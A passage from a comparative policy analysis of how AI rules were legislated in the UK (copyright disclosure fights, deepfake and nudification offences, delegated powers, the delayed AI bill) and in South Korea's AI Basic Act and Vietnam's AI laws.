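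Ministers, led by the technology secretary Peter Kyle, argued that disclosure, licensing and technical standards should be dealt with together, and that Parliament should not settle one of them before the government had studied the consultation responses. Supporters of the amendment replied that the copying was already happening. Both points are fair, but the government weakened its own by announcing a preferred option before the consultation began.

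Kidron's main leverage was that the whole bill would fall if each house insisted on its position and neither offered an alternative. On June 4 a minister told peers that this would be unprecedented and listed what they would lose, including new offences on sexual deepfakes (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025)). Chris Bryant, a minister in the Commons, made the same point six days later and added that the EU's review of British data protection also depended on the bill. Kidron and her allies had weakened the threat by saying they did not want to destroy the bill.

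On June 11 peers accepted the government's alternative. It required ministers to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyright works in AI within nine months, instead of the twelve they had first offered, and a progress statement before then. Viscount Camrose, speaking for the Conservatives, said it was "deeply disappointing" that the government had never engaged with the substance. Peers heard that day that they had debated the bill for nearly 44 hours and spent more than a fifth of that time on these exchanges (Westminster Brief), which is more public debate than any AI rider in an American defense bill gets.

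### The copyright reports of March 2026

The government published both documents on March 18, 2026, the last day the act allowed. *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (UK government, 2026) considers four options: leaving the law alone, requiring licenses in all cases, a broad exception for AI training, and the exception with an opt-out. The consultation had drawn 11,520 responses (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*). Among people who used the online form, 88 percent wanted licenses in all cases and 3 percent backed the government's choice.

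The government dropped its preference for the opt-out and did not adopt another option. It said it would not change copyright law until it was confident the change would work, and it left disclosure to industry practice for now. The UK government's impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), illustrates the likely costs and benefits of each option and lists the missing evidence. Fairhurst's *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* (2026) describes the report as both a product of the parliamentary compromise and a statement of the government's current thinking.

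The act requires nothing further. Kidron's June version would have required a minister to give the Commons a view on the scale of infringement by mid-June 2026 and then produce a draft bill. Courts have not settled the issue either. DLA Piper (2026) notes that Getty Images dropped many of the most interesting claims in its case against Stability AI during the trial, and that any appeal was many months away.

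The opt-out that the government had favored in 2024 was no longer its policy, and the votes in the Lords probably contributed to that, along with the consultation and a loud campaign by musicians and writers. But the peers did not get the transparency duty, which was the purpose of every amendment until June.

### A deepfake offence in three bills

The Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to share a sexual deepfake of someone without consent, but making one remained legal. In April 2024 the Conservative government proposed to add an offence of making such images to its Criminal Justice Bill. A month later Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called an early election, and the unfinished bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved.

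Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer, introduced a standalone bill on the subject that September. Bills from individual members rarely become law unless the government gives them time, and hers did not. But ministers had promised an offence of their own, and Owen pressed the issue through amendments to the data bill. The government then added its offence to that bill.

The 2025 offence improved on the 2024 version, which would have required proof that the maker wanted sexual gratification or intended to cause alarm, distress or humiliation. The new offence depends on whether the person shown consented, and it also covers asking someone else to make the image. It applies only in England and Wales because criminal law is largely a matter for the devolved governments in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

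The offence failed in 2024 because of the election date. Its content and public opinion can't explain the failure, since both main parties supported it. It nearly failed again in June 2025, when it depended on the outcome of a dispute over copyright. After the data bill passed, ministers still had to choose a start date, and they did not bring the offence into force until February 2026, after the scandal over sexualized images made with Grok.

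### The Crime and Policing Act

The government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill in February 2025 with an offence covering AI tools designed to make child sexual abuse images. This made safety testing legally risky, since a developer who checked whether a model could produce such images might commit a crime if it did. A government amendment that November allowed authorized testers to run these checks.

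Baroness Bertin later proposed a ban on nudification tools in the Lords committee, and the government replaced her proposal with its own clause. Hanson and Levitt (2026), the two ministers responsible, explained in a letter of February 23 that the clause makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer a tool if a reasonable person would think it was meant for generating intimate images of a person. JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images* links the amendments of that winter to the outcry over Grok, though ministers had announced the nudification ban before the outcry, in their strategy on violence against women. The outcry probably made the ban harder to delay or weaken.

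The offence depends on what a tool is for, so a general chatbot that makes such images because its safeguards are poor may escape it. The EU's ban also covers providers without reasonable safeguards. The British act separately requires platforms to take down reported intimate images within 48 hours, the same deadline as in the US TAKE IT DOWN Act. According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026), individuals can be criminally liable if they fail to comply.

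The Online Safety Act also did not cover some chatbots, so Ofcom, the communications regulator, could investigate the platform X over Grok's images but not xAI, which provides the separate Grok app. According to Clyde & Co, the new act makes it a crime to develop or supply chatbots that generate certain prohibited material. It also lets ministers bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act.

The bill became law on April 29, 2026, fourteen months after its introduction, but MPs had finished their detailed work on it before the nudification clause existed. They could only consider the clause among the many changes that came back from the Lords.

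### Henry VIII powers

The power over chatbots is a Henry VIII power, which lets ministers change an act of Parliament by regulation. It is named after the king whose proclamations were given the force of law by a 1539 statute. In *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026), Stephenson Harwood expects the government to amend the Online Safety Act using powers in both the crime act and the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, passed the same month.

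The argument for such powers is speed. Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act with social media and search engines in mind, and within three years it was a poor fit for chatbots. Ministers can draft regulations in months, while a new bill needs a place in the government's program and may be lost when an election is called, as the deepfake offence was.

The objection to letting ministers change the law by regulation is that Parliament agrees to a change without seeing it. Members can later accept or reject the regulations but cannot amend them, and debates are short. The Commons last voted down a set of regulations in 1979. The European Commission's delegated acts raise a similar concern, but they can change only the details that the AI Act leaves open, such as the computing threshold. A British minister with a broad enough power can alter a law's main duties.

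The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act lets ministers set the age at which children can consent to online services' use of their data, but only between 13 and 16, according to Mondaq. This limit makes the power easier to defend because Parliament knows the range of possible results in advance. The act also limits how long ministers can delay using a power. They must propose the first regulations under one of its sections within a year of a progress statement, or explain the delay and propose them within six more months.

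Kidron's May amendments also relied on regulations, which the minister "must" make. The Commons objected more to the compulsion and its cost than to the delegation of power to the minister.

The latest dispute concerns the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as energy and drinking water. On October 12, 2026, the AI minister told Parliament that the government was considering how the bill could cover AI cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). A week later, the government proposed an amendment, with detailed rules and consultation to follow.

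In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objects that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models and penalize those that refuse. A foreign developer could come under the bill if a British power company used its model. Smith also objects that the clause arrived at the last real stage for amendments. This objection is strong, because industry will be able to comment on the detailed rules only after the decision to regulate foreign developers through a cybersecurity law has been made.

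### The AI bill that has not arrived

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Ministers repeatedly postponed the bill to do this, and in 2025 they talked of a broader one that might also deal with copyright. By early December 2026 the government had not introduced it.

On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that a dedicated British law would come after such an agreement, which the government hopes to reach while it leads the G20 in 2027. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further, telling the BBC that a national law could cut Britain off from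 the newest models, as *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reported on December 7.

There is some evidence for this worry. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU. But the UK had no AI act, and the rate in the EU, which has a general AI law, was only four percentage points higher. Access also depends on decisions in Washington, as the June export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 showed, so Britain could lose access to a model whatever its own law said.

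*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on November 18, makes the strongest case for a dedicated law. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists and tests leading models before release, but only because developers agree to it. Narayan's October statement describes weeks of talks with the companies and the US government to keep that access. The committee lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to make a developer report a serious incident, halt a dangerous release or let the institute test a model. In September a group of peers had asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

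Rules on pre-release testing do not fit easily into other bills, and the attempt to put some of them in the cyber bill was a stretch. Deepfakes and child abuse images have identifiable victims and fit naturally in a crime bill, so peers found bills that could include measures against them.

The argument for adding rules one sector at a time is speed. Parliament banned nudification tools within months of the Grok scandal, and existing regulators and courts can apply most of the new offences. A general act would take longer, and Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found the government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. The committee wants both targeted laws and a general duty on developers to prevent harm, with a published strategy for how they fit together.

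Ministers also have a tactical reason to delay an AI bill. Almost any amendment about AI would be within its scope, including the disclosure duty that the Lords backed twice in May 2025 by large margins, and the government still has no settled copyright policy to offer in response.

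## South Korea's merged AI act and Vietnam's AI chapter

While Britain kept postponing a general AI act, South Korea passed one by merging 19 competing bills. Vietnam first included a chapter on AI in a law on the digital technology industry, then passed a separate AI law to replace the chapter before the chapter had taken effect.

### Nineteen bills on one subject

Members of South Korea's National Assembly had been proposing general AI laws since July 2020, according to the OECD (2026). One bill from December 2022 lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Dangun Law Repeal Bills Also Fail*. Members of the new Assembly then introduced rival bills. On October 31, 2024, four civic groups critiqued the 11 bills then pending in *Civil Society Opinion on the AI Bills*. Less than four weeks later, the science committee unanimously approved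 a single bill that combined 19 separate ones.

A Korean committee merges bills by writing an "alternative" bill, which goes forward in place of the originals. The law firm Shin & Kim (2024), in *National Assembly Passes the AI Basic Act*, counted 12 bills from opposition members, five from the ruling party and two with sponsors from both. The merger gave every sponsor a share in the result, and no party had to vote for a rival's bill. Members also avoided the bargaining over unrelated subjects that omnibus bills usually involve.

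The full Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on December 26, 2024, by 260 to 1 with three abstentions. President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law earlier that month, and the Assembly had impeached him for it. Both parties supported the bill despite this crisis, which suggests that they had already firmly agreed to pass some AI law.

### What the committee kept and dropped

The 19 bills are hard to divide into industry bills and safety bills. Legal 500's *South Korea*, a lawyers' guide written before the merger, found that the bills differed in detail but shared provisions to build up the AI industry. At least four of the 11 bills in the civic groups' critique also had titles that mentioned both AI development and public trust in AI.

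The committee kept the promotion measures. The science minister must write a national AI plan every three years, and the government is to support research, technical standards, training data, data centers, small firms and exports. The act also gives a legal basis to an AI safety institute and to a national committee that the president chairs.

The rules for companies are fewer. Companies must tell users in advance when a product relies on generative or "high-impact" AI, and must label AI-made output, including deepfakes. A developer whose system exceeds a computing threshold must identify and reduce the system's risks and report the results to the ministry.

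High-impact systems are those that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in one of ten areas, including drinking water, medical devices, hiring, lending and school assessment, according to the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Their providers must have a plan for managing risks, a way to explain results and human oversight, but they only have to make an effort to assess the systems' effect on basic rights.

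The committee dropped a category of "prohibited AI" after companies objected, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill*. South Korea therefore borrowed the EU's risk-based approach without its list of bans.

The maximum fine under South Korea's AI act is 30 million won, about $20,000, while California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* lists only three grounds for a fine. A company can be fined for failing to give users advance notice, and a foreign company for failing to appoint a Korean representative. A company that neglects its safety duties can be fined only if it also ignores an order to correct the problem.

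Critics on both sides object to the act's combination of aims. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that generally favors light regulation, wrote in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) that South Korea was the first country to put a national strategy, an industrial policy and a regulatory framework in one statute. It thinks the regulation threatens to undermine the strategy and industrial policy. Civic groups thought the act's protections were too weak. The legal scholar Yang, in *The Content of Korea's AI Basic Act and Its Limits Within Social Security* (2025), sees the act as a mix of European and American approaches that leans toward industry.

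The merger is not the only cause of this, since several of the original bills already had both aims. But it left one minister to promote the industry and enforce the rules on it, an arrangement that opposition members in Canada had attacked in AIDA.

### Scrutiny of the merged text

The Assembly's work on an AI law was easy to notice, unlike a rider in a defense bill, but the merged text was less visible. When the committee approved it on November 26, Yoo (2024) reported in *South Korea's basic law on AI moves closer to final approval* that its details were still undisclosed and that the law would probably leave out the most powerful general-purpose models. In fact, the act has safety duties for systems above the computing threshold.

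The ministry's new power to investigate companies surprised some people on the science committee too. Asia Business Daily quoted an aide who said there had been "no discussion" of it. When the bill reached the Judiciary Committee on December 17, Park Jun-tae, a member of the ruling party, objected that the power had not been in the original bills, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. The public had been able to read the 19 original bills, so the clauses that most needed a second look were the ones the committee added while merging them. U.S. defense bills have a similar weakness, since some of their AI provisions first appear in the final compromise.

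The Judiciary Committee debated two other matters but changed neither provision. One was the act's exemption for AI used for defense or national security, whose scope is set by presidential decree. Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party thought this could exempt almost anything, and asked whether it could cover tracking lawmakers' locations, as had happened during the martial law crisis. The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, answered that "new legislation should be enacted for defense-related matters" if necessary.

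An official from the culture ministry then asked for a clause requiring generative AI developers to disclose a list of their training data. The minister replied that Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, who was also acting president after Yoon's impeachment, had settled the matter that morning and that the official had gone around the hierarchy. A similar proposal in Britain took up hours of public debate and several votes in the House of Lords, whereas the South Korean government had made its decision before the committee met.

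### What the decree decides

The act leaves much of its detail to a presidential decree, which the government can adopt without a vote in the Assembly. The decree can add high-impact areas to the ten in the act. It also sets the computing threshold, the exceptions to the labeling rules and the procedure for companies to ask the ministry whether their systems are high-impact. Shin & Kim expected the government to specify further details, such as what a risk plan must contain, in lower-level notices and guidelines.

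Still, South Korea's National Assembly delegated less than the Canadian government proposed to in its original AI bill, which left even the criteria for high-impact systems to cabinet. Korean members could see at least the main high-impact areas when they voted.

The ministry published a draft decree on November 12, 2025, and took comments for 40 days. The government promulgated the final version on January 21, 2026, and it took effect with the act the next day. Companies had almost 13 months to prepare for the act but only one day with the decree's final text.

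South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so the first fine can come no earlier than January 2027. Until then the ministry can still order a company to correct a breach, but it won't fine a company that disobeys. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre collected reactions to the draft decree. Civic groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent" and the definition of high-risk AI too narrow, while companies said the regulation would hurt their competitiveness.

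### Amendments before and after the start date

The Assembly first amended the law on December 31, 2025, three weeks before the act took effect. The amendment defined training data, allowed universities and companies to set up AI research institutes, and renamed the president's committee the National AI Strategy Committee. Further rules followed on July 21, 2026, covering public bodies considering AI products first and support for people who have trouble using AI, according to Edaily's *Six Months of the AI Basic Act* (2026). Companies still worried about how to tell whether a system counts as high-impact.

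In late March 2026, two months after the act took effect, the ministry set up a group of about 50 people to review the whole act. It has separate panels for legal scholars, industry and civil society. Lee Na-yeon (2026) reported in *AI Basic Act Study Group Begins Drafting Clauses* that a smaller team began writing text in September and was also looking at AI agents and robots. Where the panels disagree sharply, the team may write two versions of a clause instead of forcing a compromise.

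Members of the Assembly proposed amendments without waiting for the review. In *About Ten Bills to Amend the AI Basic Act*, An Se-jun (2026) found nine such bills between June 22 and August 3. One would let the government designate and control high-risk models that threaten national security. Others would require companies to limit what AI agents may do, or treat AI that assigns work to employees as high-impact. Two would adjust the labeling rules, one by exempting simple edits such as color correction.

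Four of the nine came from members who had sponsored bills in the 2024 merger, among them Ahn Cheol-soo, a well-known conservative. They had voted for the compromise and now wanted to change it, some toward tighter rules and some toward lighter ones. A law with several aims invites this, because amending one part gives supporters of the others a reason to ask for changes too.

The cabinet has also approved an amendment that will require the operators of government-funded projects to share AI training data through a public site, with exceptions for trade secrets, personal data, copyright and national security. It takes effect in April 2027, according to Yeon Ji-an's *AI Basic Act and Data Industry Act Amendments Pass* (2026).

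The Assembly has also changed AI policy through other laws. On August 20, 2026, it amended the privacy act to let developers use lawfully collected personal data when anonymous or pseudonymous data would not be enough (Lee Kyung-tae, *Personal Data Opened to AI Development*, 2026). The AI Basic Act gives way where another law has special rules, so the Assembly can amend it and the privacy act separately. Canada's C-27 put privacy and AI rules in one bill, and neither part passed.

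A bill from September would give people rights that the Basic Act lacks or states only weakly, such as a right to have AI decisions in public services reviewed. In *AI Basic Society Bill Introduced*, Kim Mi-jeong (2026) described the bill as a supplement to an act designed around industry, technology and safety.

Members introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in the current Assembly's first 29 months, through October 19, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. The National AI Strategy Committee responded on November 6 with a rule that all ministries should amend the Basic Act or another existing law before proposing a new one, according to Kim Dong-won (2026), in *AI Legislation to Amend Existing Laws First*. The committee made an exception for defense and national security, where it wants a separate law. Yoo had suggested this follow-up legislation almost two years earlier,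 and it is still only a plan.

### Vietnam's chapter and its replacement

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the Law on Digital Technology Industry on June 14, 2025, to take effect on January 1, 2026. VietNamNet reported that it had 51 articles in six chapters, including one chapter on AI. According to Morrison Foerster, the law also covered semiconductors, digital assets, preferences in public purchasing, and "sandboxes" in which companies can test new products under supervision. *DFDL Vietnam Legal Update*, a law firm's article in Kaohoon International, called it the country's first comprehensive framework for digital assets. The digital asset provisions probably drew some attention away from AI.

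Vietnam's AI chapter included core principles and a transparency rule. Article 44 required that people be told when they were interacting directly with an AI system, unless this was obvious, and that certain AI-made digital products carry identifying marks.

On December 10, the same Assembly passed a separate Law on Artificial Intelligence, with 429 of 434 deputies in favor (Viet Nam News, *Vietnam's National Assembly passes first-ever law on artificial intelligence*, 2025). The new law replaced the AI provisions of the June law when it took effect on March 1, 2026 (Rajah & Tann Asia, *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*), so the AI chapter applied for two months.

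| | Subjects | Passed | In force | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | AI | December 26, 2024 | January 22, 2026 | Almost 13 months |
| Vietnam, Law on Digital Technology Industry | AI, semiconductors, digital assets and others | June 14, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | Six and a half months |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | AI | December 10, 2025 | March 1, 2026 | Under three months |

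Vietnam's new law has 35 articles in eight chapters, all on AI, and covers research, development, supply, deployment and use. One chapter classifies systems by risk and sets out how to manage them, according to the outline in Viet Law's *Official*, and another deals with infrastructure. Rajah & Tann Asia found that much of the law came from the EU's AI Act. Unlike the Korean act, Vietnam's law lists prohibited acts.

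Officials gave general reasons for the switch to a separate AI law. Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam's first AI Law to take effect from March 2026* (2025) reported the official position that the law was "an urgent requirement" to carry out resolutions of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top body, and to create a specialized legal framework. Lao Dong's *Artificial Intelligence Law helps Vietnam enter the race to master technology* described legal gaps, including unclear liability when AI causes harm and no stable legal basis for investment. Tran Van Son, an official at the science ministry, told the newspaper that a separate law was inevitable.

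These are good reasons for having AI rules, but they don't explain why a chapter the same deputies had passed in June was no longer enough by December. The problems Lao Dong described were not new, and the chapter had not yet taken effect, so there was no experience to show that it worked badly. The most likely explanation is that the leadership's ambitions for AI policy had grown, and that a chapter placed between those on semiconductors and digital assets had little room for a system of risk classes.

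That explanation is hard to check. Most published accounts come from the government, the state press or law firms summarizing the law for clients, all of which have little reason to describe disagreements. The drafters may have intended the chapter as a placeholder from the start, or one ministry may have won an argument with another. The 429 votes are weak evidence either way, since deputies in a one-party state rarely vote down a government bill.

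### Which was easier to examine and to change

The public record of the Korean law includes 19 published bills, two committee debates and a 40-day consultation on the decree. It also shows weaknesses in the process, including the committee's late addition of an investigation power. For Vietnam, it is easy to find what the Assembly passed but hard to find who asked for what. Vietnam's political system explains much of that difference, so it is only weak evidence against putting AI in an industry law.

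Vietnam replaced its whole AI chapter in under six months, while South Korea was still drafting a general revision of its act nearly a year after the act took effect. Here too, the political system matters more than the type of bill, because Vietnamese leaders did not have to win over an opposition party or give civic groups a panel. The Korean government can, however, change the decree without the Assembly, as it did in July 2026.

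The two governments have also reached opposite conclusions about where AI rules belong. Vietnam moved them out of a broad law into one of their own. South Korea's rule is to amend existing laws first, which will add more subjects to an act that already has to serve industry and safety, and would also have to serve citizens' rights in public services if the September bill passes.
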